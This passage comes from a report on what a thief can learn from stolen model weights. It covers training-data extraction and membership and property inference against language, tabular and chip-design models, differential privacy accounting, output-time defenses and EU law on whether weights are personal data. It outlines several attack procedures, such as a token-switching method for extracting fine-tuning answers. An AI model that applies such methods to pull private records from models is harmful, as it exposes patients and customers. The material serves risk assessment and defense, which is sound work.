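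The attacks' success also depends on how the bank writes its tables as text. On the housing data, the strongest attack reached 0.93 when each value followed its column name in a plain line, but no attack exceeded 0.62 when the same data was in JSON, a format with more punctuation. German and colleagues suggest that such formats may reduce the risk. That may be too optimistic, because the repeated column names and brackets could just be interfering with these attacks, and a thief could design one that ignores the repeated text. The attacks also worked best when the attacker used the training format, which stolen settings files might reveal.

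### Designs, formulas and code

For a manufacturer, the sensitive information is often a design, a formula or the temperature at which a process works, and the victim is the company itself. Membership inference is usually less useful to the thief here, because a rival who already had the complete recipe would gain little by confirming that the model trained on it. Extraction is the greater danger, even if the copy is inexact, because an engineer can repair a design that is nearly right. Errors matter more in a patient's note, since an investigator can do little with one in which half the facts are wrong.

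Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tried to recover the pairs of instructions and answers that companies use for fine-tuning. They asked a fine-tuned model 10,000 questions from its training data, and it never reproduced a training answer exactly. But when they supplied the correct answer up to a certain point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83 percent of the time. Some of those tokens would be easy to predict without having seen the answer, but the result suggests that a model can retain much of an answer and still fail to reproduce it after generating one different word.

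Their method looks for the places where this might have happened:

1. Ask the fine-tuned model the question and mark up to ten places where it gave its chosen token a probability below 80 percent.
2. At each of these places, switch to the second most likely token and let the model finish the answer.
3. Have a base model continue from the same places.
4. Keep two of the fine-tuned model's answers: the one most like the base model's answers, and the one least like its own other answers.

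The first choice is meant to catch examples that the model learned only weakly, and the second to catch those it learned thoroughly. Li and Wang tested the method on 3,000 examples each from public datasets of programming and mathematics problems. The scores below measure overlap in short word sequences, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | Data | Ordinary prompting | New method |
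|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | Answer | Code | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| A quarter of its words | Answer | Code | 0.569 | 0.614 |
| Whole instruction | Answer | Mathematics | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| A quarter of its words | Answer | Mathematics | 0.227 | 0.296 |
| Whole answer | Instruction | Code | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| Whole answer | Instruction | Mathematics | 0.181 | 0.227 |

The improvement is consistent but small. These scores also don't separate memorization from skill, because a good programming model might write a similar answer from the full instruction without ever having seen the example. The researchers trained all the weights, so the results may not apply to adapters.

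The extracted material can still be useful to a competitor. A new model trained on 9,000 extracted mathematics examples scored 12.5 on a standard mathematics test, compared with 11.0 for one trained on the results of ordinary prompting.

Li and Wang consider an attacker who sees the token probabilities but not the weights. They propose that the company running the model report altered probabilities, which makes it harder to find the places where the model's predictions are uncertain. This defense does not help once a thief has the weights.

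They also tested a model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a user's whole message, their method recovered the reply with an overlap of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for ordinary prompting. This is some indication of what might happen with a bank's customer-service model. But it is little evidence of whether a thief could recover customers' messages, because the attacker in this test already had the users' messages.

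### Chip designs

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLeaky*, used their own proprietary data, 703 circuit modules from research projects that had produced working chip designs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, a public language model, on these modules and a public dataset, then asked it to reproduce each module. To test the worst case, they prompted it with the exact training instructions, which included the module's name, inputs and outputs.

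With the settings that leaked most by this measure, the model generated 38 percent of the modules with a structure at least 60 percent similar to the original. The researchers also checked whether the circuits behaved the same way, since very different code can describe the same hardware. On average, 18 to 47 percent of the points they compared matched, depending on the settings. This doesn't mean that the model copied 47 percent of the designs.

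It is hard to say how much of this was memorization. The highest score for behavior came after a single training pass with the smallest updates, when the model should have memorized least. The leakage test also lacked a comparison model trained without the modules.

A separate test of how well the models write code did include a comparison model trained without the private designs. Wang and colleagues gave each model a summary of a module and ten attempts to write it, and counted a success if at least 80 percent of the comparison points matched. The best model succeeded for 40 percent of the modules, compared with about 29 percent for the same model trained without the private designs, so those designs accounted for about 11 percentage points. The gap might be wider with the exact training instructions, but a manufacturer should run this comparison before concluding that its designs have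 leaked.

The researchers also tried locking the designs before training by adding inputs so that a circuit works only with a secret key. This reduced the match in behavior by about 10 points on average, but it also made the best model worse at writing circuits. *CircuitGuard* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) instead suppresses 275 internal features linked to memorization and reports up to 80 percent less similarity to proprietary designs. This suppression doesn't help if a thief takes the original weights without it.

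Ordinary software adds another risk because programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in their code. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) cites evidence that public code collections contain such credentials, as well as personal identifiers. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) lists several studies that tried to extract credentials from models. Credentials can be changed, unlike a diagnosis, so the owner can search the training code for them and replace them all on the day of the theft, without waiting to find out whether the model memorized them.

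Much of what code models memorize is harmless. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models often reproduced license notices, which appear in many files, but also reproduced some unique snippets.

### Facts about the whole dataset

A rival may care less about any one record than about a total, such as a factory's defect rate or the share of a bank's customers who are behind on their loans. Property inference means using a model to learn such a fact about its training data. The usual attack has four steps:

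1. Collect similar data and build many datasets from it, for example half with a 2 percent defect rate and half with 5 percent.
2. Train a shadow model on each dataset.
3. Train another classifier to tell the two groups of models apart from their weights.
4. Run that classifier on the stolen model.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on training data, notes that this attack takes a lot of computation because it requires training so many models. Later versions of the attack use only the models' outputs. The property they reveal can be unrelated to the model's purpose. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people by race and reveals the ratio of men to women in its training data.

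A thief can sometimes read facts about the training data directly from a stolen model file, with little need for an attack. The first node of a scikit-learn decision tree counts all of the tree's training records, so a model stolen from a lender may show what share of those records were defaults. But developers often add extra examples of rare events, or remove common ones, to help the model learn. A factory with a 1 percent defect rate might train on equal numbers of good and bad parts, and a thief could then mistake the 50 percent share in the training data for the factory's actual defect rate.

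Protecting single records doesn't prevent this, because no single record matters much. In a dataset of 100,000 parts, removing one changes the defect rate by at most about 0.001 percentage points. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) describes the target as the population behind the data, and the developer wants the model to learn about that population. Differential privacy's limit on the odds, *e*^ε, covers a change to only one record. For two datasets that differ in *k* records, the limit is

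*e*^(*k*ε).

Raising the defect rate from 2 to 5 percent means changing 3,000 of the 100,000 records. Even with epsilon at 1, the limit is *e*^3000, which is too large to rule anything out. The added noise might make the attack harder in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover that.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk because it reveals nothing specific about any one person. That is mostly right for individuals, but a company could lose valuable information even if a thief never identified any of its customers. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a study of defenses, gives the example of a business that wants to hide its customers' demographics.

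### Which medical findings should carry over

The causes of memorization are the same for any kind of record. More training passes increased leakage from tables, larger models usually leaked more than smaller ones, and a borrower in a rare state was easier to expose than one in a common state. A bank should therefore expect some customers to be at much higher risk than average. It can audit their risk with the method Knolle and colleagues used for patients, keeping all of a customer's transactions together. This may be faster than in a hospital, since a credit model built from trees often takes minutes to train.

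It is less clear whether an attack like the appointment-reminder one would work on a bank's models. That attack depended on notes in which a patient's name and visit details came just before the medical text. A credit model isn't trained on text like this, but a language model trained on complaint letters or call transcripts might be. None of the financial experiments tested whether prompting a model with a customer's name and account details would make it reproduce the rest of that customer's messages.

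The results on chip designs don't show whether a thief could recover a temperature or a recipe from a model trained on sensor readings. The closest research is probably on models that forecast a series of measurements. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) discusses healthcare and finance as the industries at risk. Readings from one production run may closely resemble those from the next, which would make a single run hard to identify but the usual operating conditions easy to infer. A manufacturer can test this by training one model on data that includes a secret process and another on data that leaves it out, then checking how much better the first predicts that process's settings.

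## What differential privacy guarantees once the weights are gone

Unlike an audit, differential privacy limits how well even attacks nobody has invented yet can work, and the limit still holds after someone steals the weights. But the limit can be so loose that it rules out almost nothing, so the model's owner has to work out what it guarantees for one patient.

### The definition

Take a clinic's dataset that includes one woman's note, and the same dataset without it. Training involves randomness, so either dataset could produce many different sets of weights. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Training is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any group of possible results R,

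Pr[result in R with the record] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[result in R without it] + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. When epsilon is 0.1, the woman's note can make no result more than about 11 percent likelier (leaving delta aside). When it is 1, the limit is 2.7 times as likely, and when it is 8, about 3,000 times.

Delta should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A program that published each record outright with a probability of one in a thousand would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.001, yet on 10,000 records it would publish about ten of them.

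### How private training works

In ordinary training, an unusual record can move the weights a long way. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how far any record can move them and hides what remains under noise:

1. Pick a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C down to that length.
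3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise, divide by the batch size and update the weights.
4. Add the privacy spent on this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Jawad and colleagues, who tested DP-SGD as a defense against their own attack, write steps 2 and 3 as

clipped gradient = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖ / C)

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / K.

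Here ‖*g*‖ is the length of a record's gradient and K is the batch size. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC for each weight, so a larger σ means more privacy. If C is 1, a routine note's gradient of length 0.5 stays unchanged, while a rare-disease note's gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its length.

The accounting in step 4 is easiest to follow with a measure called μ, which Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, use instead of epsilon. It is the distance one record can shift the result, counted in standard deviations of the noise. If σ is 10, adding one record shifts the sum by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so μ is 0.1 for that step. Over many steps the squares add up:

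μ_total² = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ².

A hundred such steps give a total μ of 1. Each step of real training adds less privacy loss than these do, because training picks batches at random and a given record is missing from most of them.

### Which stolen files the guarantee covers

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the weights, and nothing a thief does with the weights afterwards can raise that limit. Researchers call this property post-processing. The limit holds even if the thief has unlimited computing power, compares the model with its base, trains it further or waits ten years for a better attack. It also holds if the thief already has every other patient's record.

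It doesn't extend to everything else in the folder.

| Stolen item | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes |
| Checkpoints from the private training run | Usually, because standard accounting assumes that the attacker sees every update |
| Checkpoints from trial runs without noise | No |
| Optimizer state | Yes, if it was built only from noisy gradients |
| Logs with losses or sample records | No |
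| Lists of which records were in which batch | No, and they can weaken the guarantee for the weights |
| Random seed | No, and a thief may be able to regenerate the noise with it |
| Base model that the hospital had already tuned on patient records without noise | No |
| Retrieval index or training files | No |

A computer usually generates noise from a starting number, the random seed, which developers often save so they can repeat a run. A thief who has the seed, the code and the checkpoints might be able to subtract the noise from each update. Alrawajfeh and colleagues use an ordinary noise generator for their benchmarks but tell anyone releasing a model trained on real records to use a cryptographically secure one.

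The base model matters because the guarantee covers only the data used in the private run. If a hospital first trained a model on ten years of notes without differential privacy, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on last year's notes, the guarantee does not cover the earlier notes. For this reason, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) and called pretraining on medical databases unacceptable.

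Privacy loss also accumulates across differentially private models trained on the same records. If a thief takes four quarterly versions of a credit model, each with an epsilon of 1, the simplest composition rule gives a combined epsilon of 4 for a customer whose data was used to train all four.

### Turning epsilon into a limit on attacks

"The attack says yes" is one possible group of results, so the definition applies to it directly:

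TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ.

For large epsilons the right-hand side can exceed 100 percent. A tighter limit then comes from applying the definition to the attack's "no" answers:

TPR ≤ 1 − *e*^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR).

Both constraints apply to any attack. The table gives the largest share of members that any attack could find, assuming delta is small enough to ignore.

| Epsilon | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
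|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 30% |

With an epsilon of 1, a thief can learn little about who was in the training data. On the earlier list of 1,000 candidates with 50 members, at most 12.5 percent of the people an attack flagged would be members, whatever the cutoff. That limit rises to 51 percent with an epsilon of 3 and 99 percent with an epsilon of 8. An epsilon of 8 therefore guarantees almost nothing at ordinary cutoffs, though it still offers some protection against a blackmailer who wants to be nearly certain.

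The actual protection is often better than this. The same training run satisfies the definition for many pairs of epsilon and delta, and quoting only one pair discards the rest. If the training behaves like a single addition of bell-curve noise, an epsilon of 8 with a delta of one in 100,000 is equivalent to a μ of about 1.67, and the exact limit is

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

This gives 25 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, instead of 99.97 percent. An owner should therefore ask the developer for μ or the whole curve. Kulynych and colleagues use the 2020 US census, whose state-level release had an epsilon of 10.6, to show how large the difference can be. Under a standard calculation, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case. A more careful older method gives 73 points, and theirs gives 52.

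They also prove that the same curve limits attribute inference and reconstruction. The owner replaces the false-positive rate with the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the target's record, so the protection depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Suppose a note contains a seven-digit phone number, which a thief has a one in ten million chance of guessing. With an epsilon of 8, the simple formula limits the thief's chance to 0.03 percent. If the secret is instead an HIV status that the thief already puts at 50 percent, the limit is 99.98 percent, which is almost no protection.

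The starting chance has to account for anything the thief could infer from other patients' records, because differential privacy doesn't limit what a model reveals through general patterns or about the dataset as a whole.

### What counts as one unit

Everything so far concerns a single record, but a patient usually has several. If the guarantee covers one record with an epsilon of 1, then for a patient with five records the simplest rule gives

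ε_patient = 5 × 1 = 5.

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the limit on the attack rises from 2.7 percent to about 99 percent. Delta also grows, by a factor of about 86. The tighter accounting helps, but not enough. With a μ of 0.4, the limit is also 2.7 percent for one record, but it rises to 37 percent for five. The family-practice patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had 14 notes on average. A per-note epsilon of 1 would have given them practically no guarantee, because *e*^14 is about 1.2 million.

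OpenDP's *The Local Model* illustrates the choice of unit with taxi trips. A guarantee for each trip hides whether a particular trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips a person took. A guarantee for each person hides whether that person took any trips. A guarantee for each user account falls in between, because one person may open several accounts. Hospitals have the same problem if a patient registers twice under different numbers.

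To protect whole patients, a developer can add up each patient's gradients before clipping, so that a patient with 14 notes can have no more influence than a patient with one. Capping the number of notes per patient also helps. Either way, the model learns less from the patients with the most notes. The developer has to know which records belong to which patient. Ziller and colleagues did not have this information for RadImageNet, a public collection of over 1.3 million scans, so their guarantees on that dataset are per image. They acknowledge that protection for patients with several images might be much weaker.

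Even a patient-level guarantee can miss facts about a patient that appear in someone else's records. A child's notes may describe the mother's depression, and if the developer filed them under the child, the mother's guarantee doesn't cover them. Kulynych and colleagues raise the same problem for text from the internet, where facts about one person are scattered over many documents.

### Very large epsilons

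Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals should use differential privacy even with an epsilon so large that it provides no meaningful theoretical guarantee. They trained models on three medical datasets and attacked them with one of the strongest known reconstruction methods. The attack recovered every image when the models were trained without differential privacy, but none when they were trained with an epsilon of a billion on the two smaller datasets and a trillion on RadImageNet. With an epsilon of a quadrillion, however, it closely reconstructed 39 percent of the liver scans.

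Reconstruction is easier to stop than membership inference because an image is made up of millions of bits, while membership is a single bit. A small amount of noise can ruin the image but is much less likely to hide membership. Balle and colleagues found that loose differential privacy stopped their reconstruction attack, which worked from a finished model's weights.

Ziller and colleagues, though, tested an attack by a dishonest server in federated learning, which could redesign the model and demand the gradient of one image at a time. When the server had to use the normal batch size of 3,328, it recovered less than 5 percent of the RadImageNet images even without noise. A thief with only the final weights sees the combined effect of many batches, so the noise defeated an attack that the thief couldn't have carried out anyway. The result is still somewhat reassuring for images, but it is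 little evidence about text, where a sensitive detail can be as small as a phone number, which holds about 23 bits, or a diagnosis, which may hold one.

The researchers also considered membership inference to have very little practical relevance, because an attacker who already has someone's record has little reason to attack the model. That reasoning doesn't hold for a clinic whose patients all share a diagnosis, such as the HIV clinic, because membership reveals the diagnosis. Two of the researchers, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, later worked on the 2026 study by Knolle and colleagues, in which membership inference identified some patients almost every time.

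Training with a very large epsilon is therefore probably better than training without differential privacy if the worry is that someone will rebuild a scan. But it gives the model's owner no basis for telling patients that a thief can't confirm they were in the training data. Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their results as permission to use any epsilon, because a future attack might come closer to the theoretical limit.

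### What the noise costs

They argue for large epsilons because small ones can make a medical model useless. Their scores are below, where 100 percent is perfect.

| Epsilon | RadImageNet, diagnosis | Skin photographs, need for treatment | CT scans, outline of liver | CT scans, outline of tumor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 5.6% |
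| A billion (a trillion for RadImageNet) | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No differential privacy | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

Dataset size explains much of the pattern. The datasets held over a million RadImageNet scans, about 10,000 skin photographs and only 131 CT scans. When a dataset is small, each batch contains a larger share of the records, and the model usually needs more passes over the data. Each record therefore takes part in more training steps, and the developer has to add more noise.

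The tumor column shows how sharply accuracy can fall on anything small or rare. With an epsilon of 20, the model's score fell by 14 percent on livers and 80 percent on tumors. Small groups of patients can be affected in the same way. If noise typically shifts a total by five patients, the error is half a percent in a group of 1,000 but 50 percent in a group of ten. Clipping makes this worse, because patients unlike the rest tend to have the longest gradients, which clipping shortens the most. Knolle and colleagues found that underrepresented patients were disproportionately exposed to attacks, so the people who most need differential privacy may also get the worst predictions from a model trained with it. A hospital should check accuracy separately for its small groups before relying on such a model.

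Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on synthetic clinical notes, with and without DP-SGD. With DP-SGD, the AUC of their HT-MIA attack fell from 0.73 to 0.50 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.57 to 0.50 for GPT-2, so on average the attack did no better than guessing. They then tested the models on medical questions.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | Qwen3-0.6B, DP-SGD | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, DP-SGD |
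|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 55.8% | 46.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| Clinical knowledge | 26.8% | 21.5% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| College biology | 25.7% | 25.7% | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| MedMCQA | 28.9% | 28.9% | 29.2% | 26.5% |

Only the PubMedQA results give much indication of how far DP-SGD lowered accuracy. The other three tests offer four answers per question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and the models scored barely above that even without DP-SGD. PubMedQA has three possible answers, and GPT-2 with DP-SGD did about as well as guessing. Jawad and colleagues do not give an epsilon for these models, so the experiment shows that some amount of noise defeated their attack and lowered accuracy. It doesn't show what a stronger attack could do, or whether a few records remained exposed.

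Some of the accuracy lost to differential privacy is lost because the risk is overestimated. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with private adapters to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and allowed an attacker's chance of success to rise by at most 15 percentage points. With an older method of calculating the risk, they had to add so much noise that accuracy was 52 percent, barely better than guessing. With their own method, they could add about 20 percent less noise for the same risk, and accuracy rose to 70 percent.

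Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their X-ray model with differential privacy, and the model lost almost no diagnostic accuracy. Starting from a good public model seems the most promising way to limit the loss of accuracy, as long as that model wasn't trained on patient data.

### A private model for tables

In October 2026, Alrawajfeh and colleagues applied the same idea to tables with a model called PrivTab. They trained it once on millions of simulated tables with the privacy noise included, so that it learned to predict from noisy information. A hospital that uses PrivTab does no training. The model reads the hospital's labeled rows once, condenses them into a short noisy summary, and makes all its predictions from that summary.

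To build the summary, PrivTab turns each row into a list of numbers whose length can't exceed a fixed limit, adds the lists together and then adds noise. It does this three times for 128 parts of the summary. The noise for each number has a standard deviation of

σ = 2 × √(128 × 3) / μ ≈ 39 / μ,

or about 98 when μ is 0.4. The noise stays the same however many rows there are, while a pattern that many rows share grows with each row that fits it. A pattern in 5,000 rows can therefore stand out clearly, and one patient's row can't.

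Unlike TabPFN, PrivTab doesn't need the labeled rows after it has made the summary. A thief who copies a PrivTab installation therefore gets only the summary, which the guarantee covers, unless the hospital stored the original table with it.

The researchers audited PrivTab on 1,014 maternal-health records with the likelihood-ratio attack. They built 4,000 versions, each from a random half of the records, and measured how well the attack detected whether each record had been used. The table compares the theoretical limit on the attack's AUC, Φ(μ/√2), with the AUC that only the most exposed 5 percent of records exceeded. The last column shows the average loss in prediction AUC relative to ordinary logistic regression on 33 public datasets.

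| μ | Theoretical limit | AUC exceeded by the most exposed 5% | Loss in prediction AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.515 | 0.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.519 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.526 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.537 | 0.015 |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.554 | 0.009 |
| TabPFN, no privacy | None | 0.864 | Not compared |

An owner should plan around the theoretical limit, because the attack in this audit used only the model's predictions. In a separate test, the researchers gave an attacker the exact values to which noise was added for a pair of worst-case datasets, and the attacker's success matched the limit.

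At a μ of 0.4, PrivTab's loss was about half that of a private neural network (0.051) or private logistic regression (0.047). At a μ of 1.6, the private neural network matched ordinary logistic regression and did slightly better than PrivTab. PrivTab also took only about ten milliseconds to process a dataset, while the others needed minutes of training and private tuning.

The main benchmark treated each column's average and spread as public, so it did not count the privacy loss from rescaling. Software usually rescales columns with these figures before a model processes the table, and they are also computed from the patients' data. In a smaller test on five datasets, the researchers protected them too, with a μ of 0.24 for rescaling and 0.32 for prediction, for a total of 0.4. PrivTab also assumes one row per person and can only sort people into categories, so it would not suit a bank that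 wants to use every transaction or predict an amount.

### Defenses that act when the model answers

Many simpler defenses, such as filtering names from the output or rounding probabilities, don't change the weights, so they don't affect a thief who runs the model elsewhere.

The method in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) belongs with them, despite the word "provably" in the title. It combines two separately fine-tuned models to produce each token. If only one of them trained on a particular secret, the other is meant to keep that secret out of the output.

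Segal and colleagues use the example of a digit in a phone number. One model has memorized the digit and gives it a probability of 91 percent, leaving 1 percent for each of the others. The other model was not trained on the number and gives every digit 10 percent. If the service takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, the memorized digit still gets 53 percent, because the first model gives all the other digits such low probabilities. They therefore first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which largely removes this effect. The memorized digit then gets 15 percent, not much above a random guess.

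They also reset most tokens to the base model's values and keep only the changes that matter most, which in their tests meant 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They report stronger protection than the other methods of this type they compared, with no visible loss in quality.

The guarantee applies to the models' combined output, and Segal and colleagues designed it for attackers who can only send queries. A thief who has both models can run the first one alone and read off the digit at 91 percent. The second model may also help the thief. It learned the same clinic's style without seeing this record, which makes it a better reference model for membership inference than the public base model. Losing both could therefore be worse than losing one ordinary model.

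If the owner kept the two models on separate systems and lost only one, the records used to train the other would be safe. The people whose records were used to train the stolen model would have no protection unless the owner had trained it with differential privacy.

### Deduplication and fewer passes

Removing repeated text and stopping training early do change the weights, so their benefit survives a theft, but neither comes with a proven guarantee. Deduplication should greatly reduce the risk that a model will output a phone number, because the number of copies mattered so much in the tests by Noor and colleagues. But it has to catch near-copies as well as exact ones, since a doctor may change a few words when pasting last month's note. It also leaves one copy in the data, and membership inference can work on records that appear only once.

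Training for fewer passes is even less dependable, because a model trained with a high learning rate can leak heavily after just one. Segal and colleagues mention a related method that leaves random tokens out of the loss. The model then never learns to predict those tokens from that text, which makes it harder for the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, but this method offers no guarantee either. They also note that newer attacks increasingly get around such measures.

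A hospital that uses DP-SGD should still deduplicate its training data. If the same phone number appears in five notes and the guarantee covers one note, the guarantee for that number weakens to five times epsilon. Removing four of the copies brings it back to epsilon.

### Checking a claimed guarantee

After a theft, an owner may have only a line in a vendor's brochure saying that the model is "differentially private". *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST SP 800-226, is the US government's guide to assessing such claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identifying anyone impossible. The guide arranges the points to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. According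 to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the company Captain Compliance, the guide recommends protecting all of a person's data as the safest default and using well-tested software libraries instead of custom code.

A usable claim would read something like this: "For each patient, epsilon is 3 and delta is one in ten million, for adding or removing all of that patient's notes. This covers rescaling, tuning and fine-tuning. The base model is public and was not trained on our records." If any part is missing, the owner should ask the developer for it. The words "adding or removing" matter because some guarantees instead compare datasets in which one record replaces another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same training can have up to twice the epsilon under that definition.

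Developers often leave tuning out of their privacy guarantees. They may train 50 versions with different settings and keep the best, but that choice also depends on the patients' data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, therefore recommends fully quantified privacy statements that include tuning. Alrawajfeh and colleagues did this for the models they compared with PrivTab, and used half of the privacy parameter μ to choose a learning rate. That still left 87 percent of μ for the final training, because the squares of the two steps' values add up to the square of the total.

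Code can also implement correct mathematics wrongly. Alrawajfeh and colleagues cite several studies that found accounting errors, wrongly scaled noise and subtle bugs in supposedly private software. They used Lean, a proof-checking program, to verify the central steps of their own proof, but point out that this doesn't verify the software that runs. So they also tested whether one row could affect the model in ways the proof didn't allow for.

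An owner can test a vendor's privacy claim by attacking the model. Suppose the vendor claims an epsilon of 1 per record, and an audit with randomly chosen members and non-members identifies 10 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the claim were true, the audit could identify at most 2.7 percent at that rate. If the audit is large enough to rule out chance, the vendor has made a mistake in the privacy accounting or the code, and the owner should treat the model as having no guarantee.

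## Whether the law treats stolen weights as personal data

An owner who has measured what a stolen model can leak still doesn't know whether the law requires them to notify anyone. Breach laws apply to defined kinds of information, and few of them mention model weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. The theft of model weights is therefore a breach if the weights are personal data, but otherwise the owner may have no duty under the GDPR to notify anyone.

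Only the legal status of the weights is in doubt. A retrieval index, a log with sample records, or a nearest-neighbor model contains the records themselves, so the law treats it like any other copied file. A manufacturer whose model was trained only on machine readings has usually lost trade secrets, which data protection laws don't cover.

Two hypothetical thefts help compare the rules. In the first, a family practice loses a model that drafts visit notes. Given a patient's appointment details, the model sometimes writes out that patient's real history, as the model trained by Ronaghi and colleagues did. In the second, an HIV clinic loses a model that turns blood-test results into a risk score. Nobody can extract a record from this model, but a membership test can identify a few patients as part of the training data almost every time, and everyone in that data has HIV.

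### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on such data always falls outside the definition. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

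1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical inference.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They look at the cost and time an attack would take, the side information available, and current technology and how it may develop.

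An average result on a membership test therefore can't show that a model is anonymous, because a few highly exposed patients, like those Knolle and colleagues found, would be enough to make it non-anonymous. The EDPB also counts inaccurate information about a person as personal data when someone infers it statistically from a model, so an owner can't dismiss an attack just because some of its answers are wrong.

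The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", whether as an AUC, a positive predictive value or an epsilon. The word comes from case law of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court held that a way of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort.

Several parts of the EDPB's opinion are directly relevant to theft. The EDPB says regulators should consider "unintended (re)use or disclosure of the model", people who were never meant to have the model, and direct access to it as well as queries. It also notes that limiting a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access from extracting data.

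It also accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download. A hospital might reasonably have judged its model anonymous on the assumption that only its doctors would query it. After a theft that assumption is false, and if the thief publishes the weights, the model is as exposed as a public one. The hospital would probably have to redo its assessment for an attacker who has the weights and plenty of time.

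The owner has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. The EDPB lists the documents that a regulator would ideally see, including the results of attack tests, the ratio of training data to weights, and the privacy techniques used in training, particularly differential privacy. Tests are evidence of resistance only to the attacks they covered. If the documents don't convince the regulator that the owner made the model anonymous, the regulator may find that the owner has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. A hospital that never tested its model would therefore find it harder to show that the model is anonymous.

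The test covers only people whose data trained the model, a limit that owners might overlook. An attacker could use the warfarin model studied by Fredrikson and colleagues to guess the genes of patients who were never in its training data, but that alone would not make the weights personal data under this test.

Before today's language models existed, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued in *Algorithms that Remember* that some models could be personal data, because attackers can infer who was in the training data or recover facts about them. The EDPB cites their article. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same view of language models that memorize personal data.

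The 2025 guidance from France's regulator, the CNIL, follows the EDPB's approach. The CNIL expects developers to analyze and document whether their models are anonymous, in many cases after attacking the models themselves. It also accepts that a service built on a model that isn't anonymous can fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make extraction unlikely enough. Those safeguards don't protect stolen weights, so a hospital that relied on them would have to assess the model without them.

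### The Hamburg authority's objection

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), it argued that a language model stores no personal data, so the GDPR does not regulate merely storing one. A chatbot's inputs and outputs can still be personal data. On this view, a thief who prompts the family practice's model for a patient's history may be handling personal data, but the practice did not lose any when the thief copied the weights.

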